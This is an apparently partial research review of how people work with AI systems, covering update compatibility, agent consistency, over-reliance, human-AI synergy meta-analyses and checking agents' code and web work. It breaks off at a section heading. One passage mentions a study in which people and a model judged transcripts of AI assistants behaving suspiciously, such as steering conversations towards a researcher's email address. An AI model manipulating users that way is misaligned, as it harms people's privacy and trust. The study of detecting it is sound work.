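The contract reviewer does better with the new system because it makes only one kind of error, which the old system also made, and makes it less often. Real updates can introduce errors where the old system made none. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the person and AI together less accurate.

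For example, suppose a clerk uses an AI to read 100 invoices, and it gets 20 wrong, all of them handwritten. She has learned that it misreads only handwritten invoices, so she checks all of those and none of the printed ones. She catches 16 errors and misses four. An update then halves the AI's errors to ten, but five of these are on printed invoices that the old version read correctly. She keeps her routine and misses six errors, one on a handwritten invoice and all five on printed ones.

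| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 80% | 90% |
| Errors on handwritten invoices | 20 | 5 |
| Errors on printed invoices | 0 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 6 |
| Clerk and AI together are right | 96% | 94% |

Her detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, though she checks the same invoices with the same skill. This time she also misses more errors.

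Bansal and colleagues describe such an update as incompatible with the user's earlier experience. A simple measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old AI got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 75 out of 80, or 94%, so an update can score fairly high and still be harmful. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors, which lets developers give up some accuracy for greater compatibility.

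The harm should fade once the clerk learns about the new errors, but that will be slow because she never looks at printed invoices. Somebody else has to find the mistakes and tell her. The same harm could occur with a more capable AI, but only if its errors follow a pattern that users can learn. Frequent updates would give users less time to relearn that pattern.

### Whether agents fail in the same places

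An AI that is right 90% of the time might always fail on the same 10% of tasks, or it might have a 10% chance of failing on each task. Users can learn which tasks to check in the first case, but not in the second.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for agents built on 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from another test, τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

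(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04.

Accuracy climbed over the period, but consistency stayed low for all the models. Even the leading models did not reliably improve on both tests, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

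Low consistency is partly a result of agents improving. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times in five is more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36. An agent's average consistency also cannot be lower than (2A − 1)², where A is its average accuracy. This minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.88 at 97%. The finding therefore applies mainly to tasks that agents complete only some of the time. On those tasks, newer agents have made it little easier for users to predict which attempts need checking.

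An agent's stated confidence might help instead. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help the user find the failures. On the customer-service tasks, models have generally become better at giving successes higher confidence than failures. On GAIA they have not noticeably improved, and some of the most recent models are worse.

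Inconsistency can expose errors. If an agent fails at random 10% of the time, two attempts at the same task will both fail only 1% of the time, so comparing them would flag nine in ten of the first attempt's failures. This works only if a second attempt does no harm, which rules out actions such as sending a payment, and it doesn't catch errors the agent makes every time.

Some inconsistent failures are still easy to notice. A 2026 evaluation of language models for marking medical assessments (also called *Beyond Accuracy*, but unrelated to the experiment described earlier) ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but produced no usable marks on at least one run, which a human marker would notice. An incorrect charge or refund is harder to spot, and this was the most common violation among all the models in the customer-service tasks, although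 the newest agents broke the rules much less often than older ones.

### Plausible wrong answers

Someone who looks in the right place still has to recognise the error. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The most capable model was GPT-4. The tasks were sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They classed about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, which meant that the model refused or gave a reply that did not answer the question.

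Users can easily notice when a model avoids a question. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and by GPT-4 avoidance had almost disappeared. Plausible wrong answers took much of its place. Failures became subtler, as in the contract example, but wrong answers could also become more common. If a model goes from 40 right, 40 avoidant and 20 wrong answers out of 100 questions to 70 right and 30 wrong, it has improved a great deal, but its users have ten more wrong answers to catch.

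Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' answers were correct. People could recognise the harder questions, on which the models made more errors, but they did not reject more of the answers to them. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which models made few errors and people judged the answers reliably, and answers to both are simple to verify. Because the survey compared easy questions with hard ones rather than older models with newer ones, it shows that people overlook many errors, but not that they overlook a larger share of a later model's errors.

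Some of this is out of date. The study left out models that use outside tools or more sophisticated reasoning, as leading models now do, and a model that can run a calculator should rarely fail at simple addition. Zhou and colleagues also found almost no range of difficulty in which errors were improbable, but newer models do better on some subjects. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found near-perfect accuracy, with the errors concentrated in questions that needed probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. A user who knew this could check the answers to those questions and skip most of the others.

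People still struggle to reject plausible wrong answers from newer models. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), which used GPT-5-mini. On the 122 low-confidence questions described earlier, participants who saw the model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

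People could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but only weakly. The model was right on 38% of these questions and, at the reported rates, on about 43% of those where people adopted its suggestion. The 61% overstates how often people accepted errors, because 22% of those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong still answered correctly, presumably because its second choice was right. People adopted a suggestion and ended up wrong on about 48% of the trials where the model was wrong.

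### Errors that people and AI share

Much of the 61% may not be over-reliance, because most people missed the questions the model got wrong whether or not they saw its suggestions. Those who did not see the suggestions could search the web, but they were right on only 19% of these questions, compared with 25% for those who saw them.

The same problem appears in the study's larger test set of 952 questions. The model was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority answer of a few people working without its help was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the majority answer was right and the model was wrong. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these three.

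| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 41.0% | 8.9% |
| People wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% |

People were right on 29% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with half of all the questions. If their errors were independent of the model's, the two rates would be the same. Someone who checks the model by comparing its answers with these people's answers can therefore correct at most 29% of its errors.

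Even that 29% is hard to reach, because nobody knows in advance whether the person or the model is right. When only one of them was right, it was the model about 76% of the time, so a rule for choosing between them would have to pick correctly more often than that to beat always following the model. The best rule tested, which compared their confidence, reached 69.3% accuracy overall, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. Perfect choices would have reached about 78%.

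Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, treat the problem generally. Let h be the person's error rate, m the AI's, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and higher if they tend to fail on the same cases. Then

Pr(both wrong) = hm + ρ√[h(1 − h)m(1 − m)]

If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time, the AI makes 20 errors in 100 cases. How many of those the person would have gotten right depends on ρ, the correlation between her errors and the AI's. She would have been right on 16 at ρ = 0, eight at ρ = 0.5 and about three at ρ = 0.8. Her value as a check therefore falls by four-fifths as ρ rises from 0 to 0.8, even though her own accuracy stays at 80%.

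They also prove a limit for a model in which each side gives an answer and a confidence level. Above some threshold of shared errors, no rule for combining these can beat the better side alone. As the two sides share more errors, they disagree less often, and neither has strong evidence in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. The predicted joint accuracy closely matched the accuracy observed in data on people and AI labelling images.

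The reasoning is more useful than the exact threshold. Guo, Wu and Yiu give a simple formula for the threshold, but it is accurate only when both partners do little better than guessing. For two partners with 80% accuracy, it gives a correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. The formula therefore cannot show how much overlap is too much for a strong AI.

The errors that remain in better models may more often be ones that people make too, since the mistakes people can easily correct may be among the first to disappear. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely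 to answer correctly. People may have gained simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

More effort does not always help either. In one of the paper's experiments, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The paper's title suggests they may have favoured evidence for an answer they had already seen. They may also have found sources with the same mistake.

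A second AI can also make the same errors as the first. In the medical genetics study, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. A doctor who asked two of them one of those questions would have seen them agree on a wrong answer when she most needed a warning.

People's and models' errors overlap less on some tasks. In the May 2026 study, people and the model judged whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one set of transcripts, the two were about equally accurate but missed different things. People caught more of the social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Human checking can help more here, but the model's confidence did not help identify which cases people should check. Across the three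 sets of deception questions, it separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. Sending cases to people by type of threat might work better, though the examples were too few to test this.

All these limits apply to checks that rely on what the person already believes. Someone who does not know whether a court case exists can look it up, and someone who could not have written a program can run it on an example with a known answer. Zhou and colleagues' participants were good at checking anagrams for a similar reason, because rearranging the letters of a proposed word is much easier than finding the word. In the May 2026 study, suggestions tended to help when they made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long story a specific claim to look for. On tedious questions, people were more likely to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, even when they could have found the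 right answer by working carefully on their own.

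## Whether people still add anything when the AI is better alone

A reviewer who catches only a few of an AI's errors may still be worth having if she corrects more answers than she spoils. To find out, an experiment has to measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Augmentation means that person and AI together do better than the person alone, and synergy means that they do better than either alone. If a person scores 60%, an AI 80% and the two together 75%, there is augmentation but no synergy, and an employer who cared only about accuracy would use the AI by itself.

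### Two meta-analyses, two generations of AI

Experiments score performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or grades. To pool them, researchers convert each difference into standard deviations, usually with a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ is the average score of people working with AI, M₂ is the average score of the baseline, and S is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and whichever of the person or the AI did better for synergy. J is a correction slightly below 1 that keeps small samples from exaggerating the effect. If people with AI average 75 points, the baseline averages 80 and S is 10, then g is about −0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

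*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Synergy, the difference from that better performer, was +0.46 where people were better alone and −0.54 where the AI was.

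Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's score.

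Part of the split comes from the choice of baseline, though. Synergy is measured against the person's own score on the birds but against the AI's score on the reviews, so someone who ignored the AI completely would show zero synergy on the birds and a shortfall of 18 points on the reviews. People gained more from the AI on the reviews (14 points) than on the birds (nine points), but they needed to gain 18 points on the reviews to match the AI.

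The same three researchers later repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and they plan to keep updating it. The figures below are from the October 26, 2026 release, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
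|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly non-generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

This is the most direct evidence that a finding about people and AI has held up after the technology changed. Old and new studies usually differ in their research groups, tasks and measures, but here the same researchers applied the same definitions and statistical model to two sets of experiments that hardly overlap. If negative synergy had been specific to older classifiers, it should have shrunk or disappeared in the newer set.

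The gap between −0.23 and −0.35 is weak evidence that synergy has become worse, because the two intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain it. Even if the drop is real, it could have occurred because AI pulled ahead on more tasks while people used it exactly as before. With the 2024 figures of +0.46 and −0.54, the average would be −0.23 if the AI was ahead in about 69% of comparisons and −0.35 if it was ahead in about 81%.

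### How far the comparison can be trusted

Synergy varies widely between experiments in the 2026 analysis, and about 94% of that variation reflects something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Without the eight statistical outliers among the 54 experiments behind that average, synergy rises to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

Those 54 experiments are also a small minority, compared with the 451 behind the augmentation figure, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would lower average synergy.

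Automating the review adds a risk of error. AI agents screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 on for full reading and included 420. A separate agent from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no such errors in 30 papers makes it unlikely that much more than a tenth of all the papers contain one. But two agents can misread an experiment's design in the same way, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this rechecking as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study.

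The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review takes months, often longer than the time between leading model releases, so the analysis can include few experiments with 2026 models. It covers the change from classifiers to generative AI, but probably not the latest agents.

The finding might also persist because researchers kept running the same kind of experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference is uncertain and no study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. If people need feedback to learn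 where an AI fails, experiments without it could keep showing negative synergy however good the AI becomes.

### The same tasks with thirteen models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) held the tasks constant and varied the model, whereas a meta-analysis compares different people doing different tasks. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them through the online platform Prolific, and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or no AI. The nine tasks, which included analysing product test results and evaluating vendors' contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Experts with more than five years in the relevant field graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher.

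The comparison with AI alone covers only analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside tools. People without AI averaged 3.5 on these tasks. People with AI reached about 4.3, whether they used the weaker models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, or the strongest models, which scored between 5 and 6 alone. Participants thus improved on the weaker models' work but did worse than the strongest models alone. This cost them money, since the strongest models' own answers would usually have earned the bonus.

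The comparison uses 167 people with AI and 109 answers from AI alone, or roughly a dozen people per model. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the model's own grade rose by about 0.5 points, while the grade of people using it fell by 0.03. Given the margin of error, the true trend for people could be between a fall of 0.33 and a rise of 0.27. People therefore did not improve as much as the models did, but they may have improved somewhat.

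Another analysis in the paper seems to contradict this, because grades on the same tasks rose by almost 0.4 points with each year of model progress. But it treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI. The paper's headline result, that each year of progress cuts task time by 8%, has the same weakness. Among AI users, those with larger models were not significantly faster.

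Merali concludes that participants made the strongest models' output worse. That may be right, but the experiment compared average grades rather than individual drafts before and after editing. Some participants may have asked only for help with a paragraph or described the task badly, and so never received an answer that would have earned a 6. They would still have done better by giving the model the whole task, but training in how to ask would help them more than a warning not to edit.

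A trial with doctors had a similar result. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that the model was GPT-4, that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. It also describes a later trial in which 92 physicians chose treatments instead of diagnoses. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, so the small gain in the diagnosis trial may not hold for other medical tasks.

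### Negative synergy is not over-reliance

It is tempting to read negative synergy as proof that people trust AI too much. For tasks with right and wrong answers, simple bookkeeping shows why this is a mistake:

joint accuracy − AI accuracy = AI errors corrected − right AI answers overturned

Both terms on the right are shares of all cases. Neither includes the AI errors that people accept, because the AI would have made them anyway. Someone who accepts everything gets the AI's score, so her synergy is zero when the AI is better alone. Accepting errors can miss a chance to beat the AI, but only false overrides can make the pair score below it. This is the earlier checking inequality without the costs. When the person is better alone, over-reliance can cause negative synergy because she gives up right answers to follow wrong advice.

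Campagner and colleagues prove a closely related result. If the AI is better alone and people never change an answer the AI agrees with, synergy occurs if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where people keep their own answer against its advice. Both kinds of mistake can also be counted in their seven clinical studies. The last column of the table shows the share of right first answers that clinicians gave up when the AI's advice was wrong.

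| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers overturned | Given up for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 | 14% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 | 15% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 | 10% |
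| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 | 36% |

In the top four studies, the AI was better alone and there was no synergy. In the bottom three, people were slightly better alone and there was synergy. This matches the split in the 2024 meta-analysis. But the two studies in which clinicians most often gave up right answers for wrong advice both found synergy. Seven studies are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are enough to show that synergy is a poor test for over-reliance.

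Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts better fit the explanation that clinicians intervened often, and too often when the AI was right. In the gut-bleeding study, clinicians rejected right advice and kept a wrong answer 649 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 75 times. In the other three studies, the first error was about six to eleven times as common as the second.

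Some recent studies of language models also count the two mistakes separately. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked whether requests for court rulings against absent defendants met the legal requirements. Reviewers accepted some of the AI's errors but caught most of them, and they gained more from its right answers than they lost from its wrong ones. Reviewers with AI help generally did better than either reviewers or the AI alone, so people can still add something when they have rules and documents to check against.

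*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, discussed earlier, reports people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The two meta-analyses, Merali's experiment and the trial with GPT-4 don't separate these cases, so they can show that people do worse than the AI but not how many of its errors people accept.

### When overestimating AI lowers output

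Two recent models explain in different ways how a better AI might fail to produce better joint work. Qi and Wang, whose worker divides her time between reviewing projects and starting new ones, build theirs on the way AI performance tends to improve with scale. Setting up a project takes time t₀. The AI then succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale turns into success on this kind of work. The worker reviews the result for time t, which fixes a failure with probability 1 − e^(−t). With total working time C, she can expect this many successful projects:

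R = [1 − e^(−αs − t)] × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s, for example from the model's version or price, but has to guess α. The table gives R for a worker who has 100 units of time and needs one unit to set up each project. The overestimating worker thinks α is three times its true value, so she believes a 20% success rate is 49%. The underestimating worker thinks α is a third of its true value, so she believes a 50% success rate is 21%.

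| AI succeeds alone | Accurate belief | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, the worker who overestimates it reviews almost nothing and completes fewer projects than she would without AI. At 50%, her mistake no longer matters, because in this example even a worker with accurate beliefs would skip the review and start another project. This assumes that a failed project does no harm beyond the lost reward. Skipping review would be a serious mistake for a lawyer whose failed projects are court filings that cite invented cases.

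A drop in quality does not always mean that the worker has misjudged the AI. In the model, as the AI's success rate rises from zero to 50%, a worker with accurate beliefs lets the share of her projects that succeed fall from 68% to 50%, because she completes so many more of them. However, the model can't reproduce Merali's result, because its review step can fix a failed project but can't make a successful one fail. Each project is therefore at least as likely to succeed as it would be with the AI alone.

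### When synergy is possible

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a person can make the AI's answer worse. The person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. An ideal user would take the overlap into account and never do worse than either party alone. But experiments suggest that people often treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor may become more confident in her diagnosis when an AI agrees with it, even though both relied on the same blood test.

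Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, where higher precision means smaller errors. The expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who counts the shared clues twice, it is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The table sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to 60%. Lower numbers are better.

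| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Together, double counting | Together, ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse, the middling one produces synergy, and the strong one performs better without her. At this overlap, synergy is possible only when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2. With less than 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps, but a strong enough one still performs better alone. If the overlap exceeds 1/2 + τ_H/[2(τ₀ + τ_H)], which is 75% here, synergy is impossible at any level of AI precision.

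Double counting looks like over-reliance with a weak AI and under-reliance with a strong one. The person gives the estimate of the weakest AI in the table about twice the ideal weight, while with the strongest AI she gives her own estimate more than three times the ideal weight. She doesn't realise that the strongest AI's answer already contains most of what she knows. Researchers who test a weak AI could therefore find a real and lasting habit but recommend the wrong remedy for a stronger system. Even without the habit, she would add little to the strongest AI, since the ideal user reduces its error by less than 1%.

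A follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), applies similar reasoning to classification. It places GPT-4o in the region where the AI alone does best, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b on the border between that region and synergy. GPT-4o overlapped less with people, which should favour synergy, but it was also more capable.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly constant from one model to the next as long as AI draws on the same kinds of information. It would change if AI gained new sources, such as a bedside sensor, or if people focused on what the AI cannot observe. Early signs suggest that dividing the work this way might help. In the 2026 meta-analysis, synergy was higher where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned the parts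 in advance.

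## Whether results about advice hold for autocomplete, agents and delegation

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI gives advice. Research on autocomplete, agents and delegation is newer and mostly concerns programming. People also accept many errors from autocomplete and agents, but accepting means something different in each case. Researchers have measured what people are willing to delegate, but not how many errors get through as a result.

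### Autocomplete

Someone who takes advice usually decides once, while a programmer can accept a suggested line of code and later change or delete it. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), developers often accept suggestions and put off checking them. Users of one JetBrains tool accept about 30% of the suggestions they see, close to the 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022. These rates are a poor measure of over-reliance, because a programmer may ignore good code that isn't what she had in mind.

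Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors to get a more direct measure. They gave 55 programming students a tool based on Google's Gemini 3 that suggested one line of code at a time. Without warning the students, they made some suggestions wrong, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. On average, students accepted about 18 suggestions unchanged, accepted and immediately edited another 18, and ignored 36. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key also tended to accept a larger share of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73).

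That correlation partly follows from how the two rates are calculated. Someone who accepts 80% of suggestions without reading them will accept about 80% of the wrong ones, and those errors also count towards the overall acceptance rate. Accepting wrong lines was only weakly linked to failing the task (a correlation of −0.17). Students could run their code, so they may have fixed many errors after accepting them. For autocomplete, the share of wrong suggestions that remain in the finished work is therefore a better measure than the share people accept.

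Running a program seldom reveals a security hole, so insecure suggestions are more likely to stay in the code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Perry and colleagues found that 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. Sandoval and colleagues found that Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10% among 58 students. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved the security of code only on more complex problems.

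Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer test with 44 professional developers and a version of Copilot based on GPT-4o. Each developer set up an encrypted connection and gave a program access to a user's Gmail account, doing one task with Copilot and the other without AI. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but the code was not significantly more secure. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. They could use Copilot's chat as well as its suggestions, so the study does not isolate the effect of autocomplete.

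The developers accepted insecure code, but it is unclear how much of this was over-reliance. Their code was no less secure with Copilot than without it, and programmers often misuse these security tools without AI. The knee study had a similar problem, since most of the AI errors that radiologists accepted were ones they had already made. Perry and colleagues' finding that AI made code less secure did not recur with the newer model, but the tasks and participants also differed.

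Another experiment looked only at how well programmers judge AI output. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 people whether a line of code correctly described what a function should return. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the lines, and half of those shown were wrong. Participants recognised 74% of the correct lines but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, much as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments on advice.

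Some newer tools suggest the next change anywhere in a file, so a programmer can press Tab repeatedly to accept one edit after another. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed 269 developers about these tools. Most said they had encountered insecure suggestions, and their descriptions of how they check suggest that they often trust code because it looks plausible. The survey relied on self-reports and did not count the errors developers accepted. All of this research concerns code, and it may not apply to prose, because a clerk who accepts a suggested sentence promising a refund can't test the email by running it.

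### Agents that seem to have succeeded

With an agent, people often start checking only when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less once a tool had proved reliable, and one recalled becoming more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then tested whether visible failures make people more careful.

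The main experiment had 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks, in two rounds of three, with an agent that edited the code directly. In each round, the agent got one task right, made an error that failed the automatic checks in another, and made a "silent" error that passed the checks in the third. In one silent error, for example, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

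Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the error, and were about as confident when they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

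| What participants did | Silent-error tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

People seldom skipped checking altogether. More often, they ran checks that could not have revealed the error. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Counting how often people check an agent's work would therefore overstate how well they catch its errors.

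Some of these failures may not be over-reliance in the strict sense. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so some beginners may have been unable to find the error or write better code themselves. It is hard to tell because no group worked without the agent. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of errors could have given a very different average.

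Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between. These samples are very small, with the 24 tasks coming from 12 people and the 11 from six. With one more success in the smaller group, a simple comparison of the two rates would not have been statistically significant. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. When the number of tasks in between is ignored, participants did about equally well on silent errors before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

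If the effect is real, it supports the view that better AI makes over-reliance worse, because people using a better agent would see fewer failures to keep them alert. The agent in this experiment made an error in two of every three tasks, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than users of a good agent normally do. Participants also saw their results after the first round, and their success rate rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second. The feedback, practice or both may explain the rise.

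### Making an agent's work easier to check

People might catch more errors if agents presented their work more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explored this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

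In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive.

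The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished task, using runs by GPT-4o. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a text that linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that readers can miss one faulty step in a summary of otherwise sensible ones.

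For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. They compared it with the original display on eight tasks that GPT-5 had completed, four of them incorrectly. The new display cut the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, but that difference is too small to mean much with 12 participants. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

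The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. So the new display apparently made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors. Participants could use a browser to redo the task, and several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

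### Approvals and interruptions in real use

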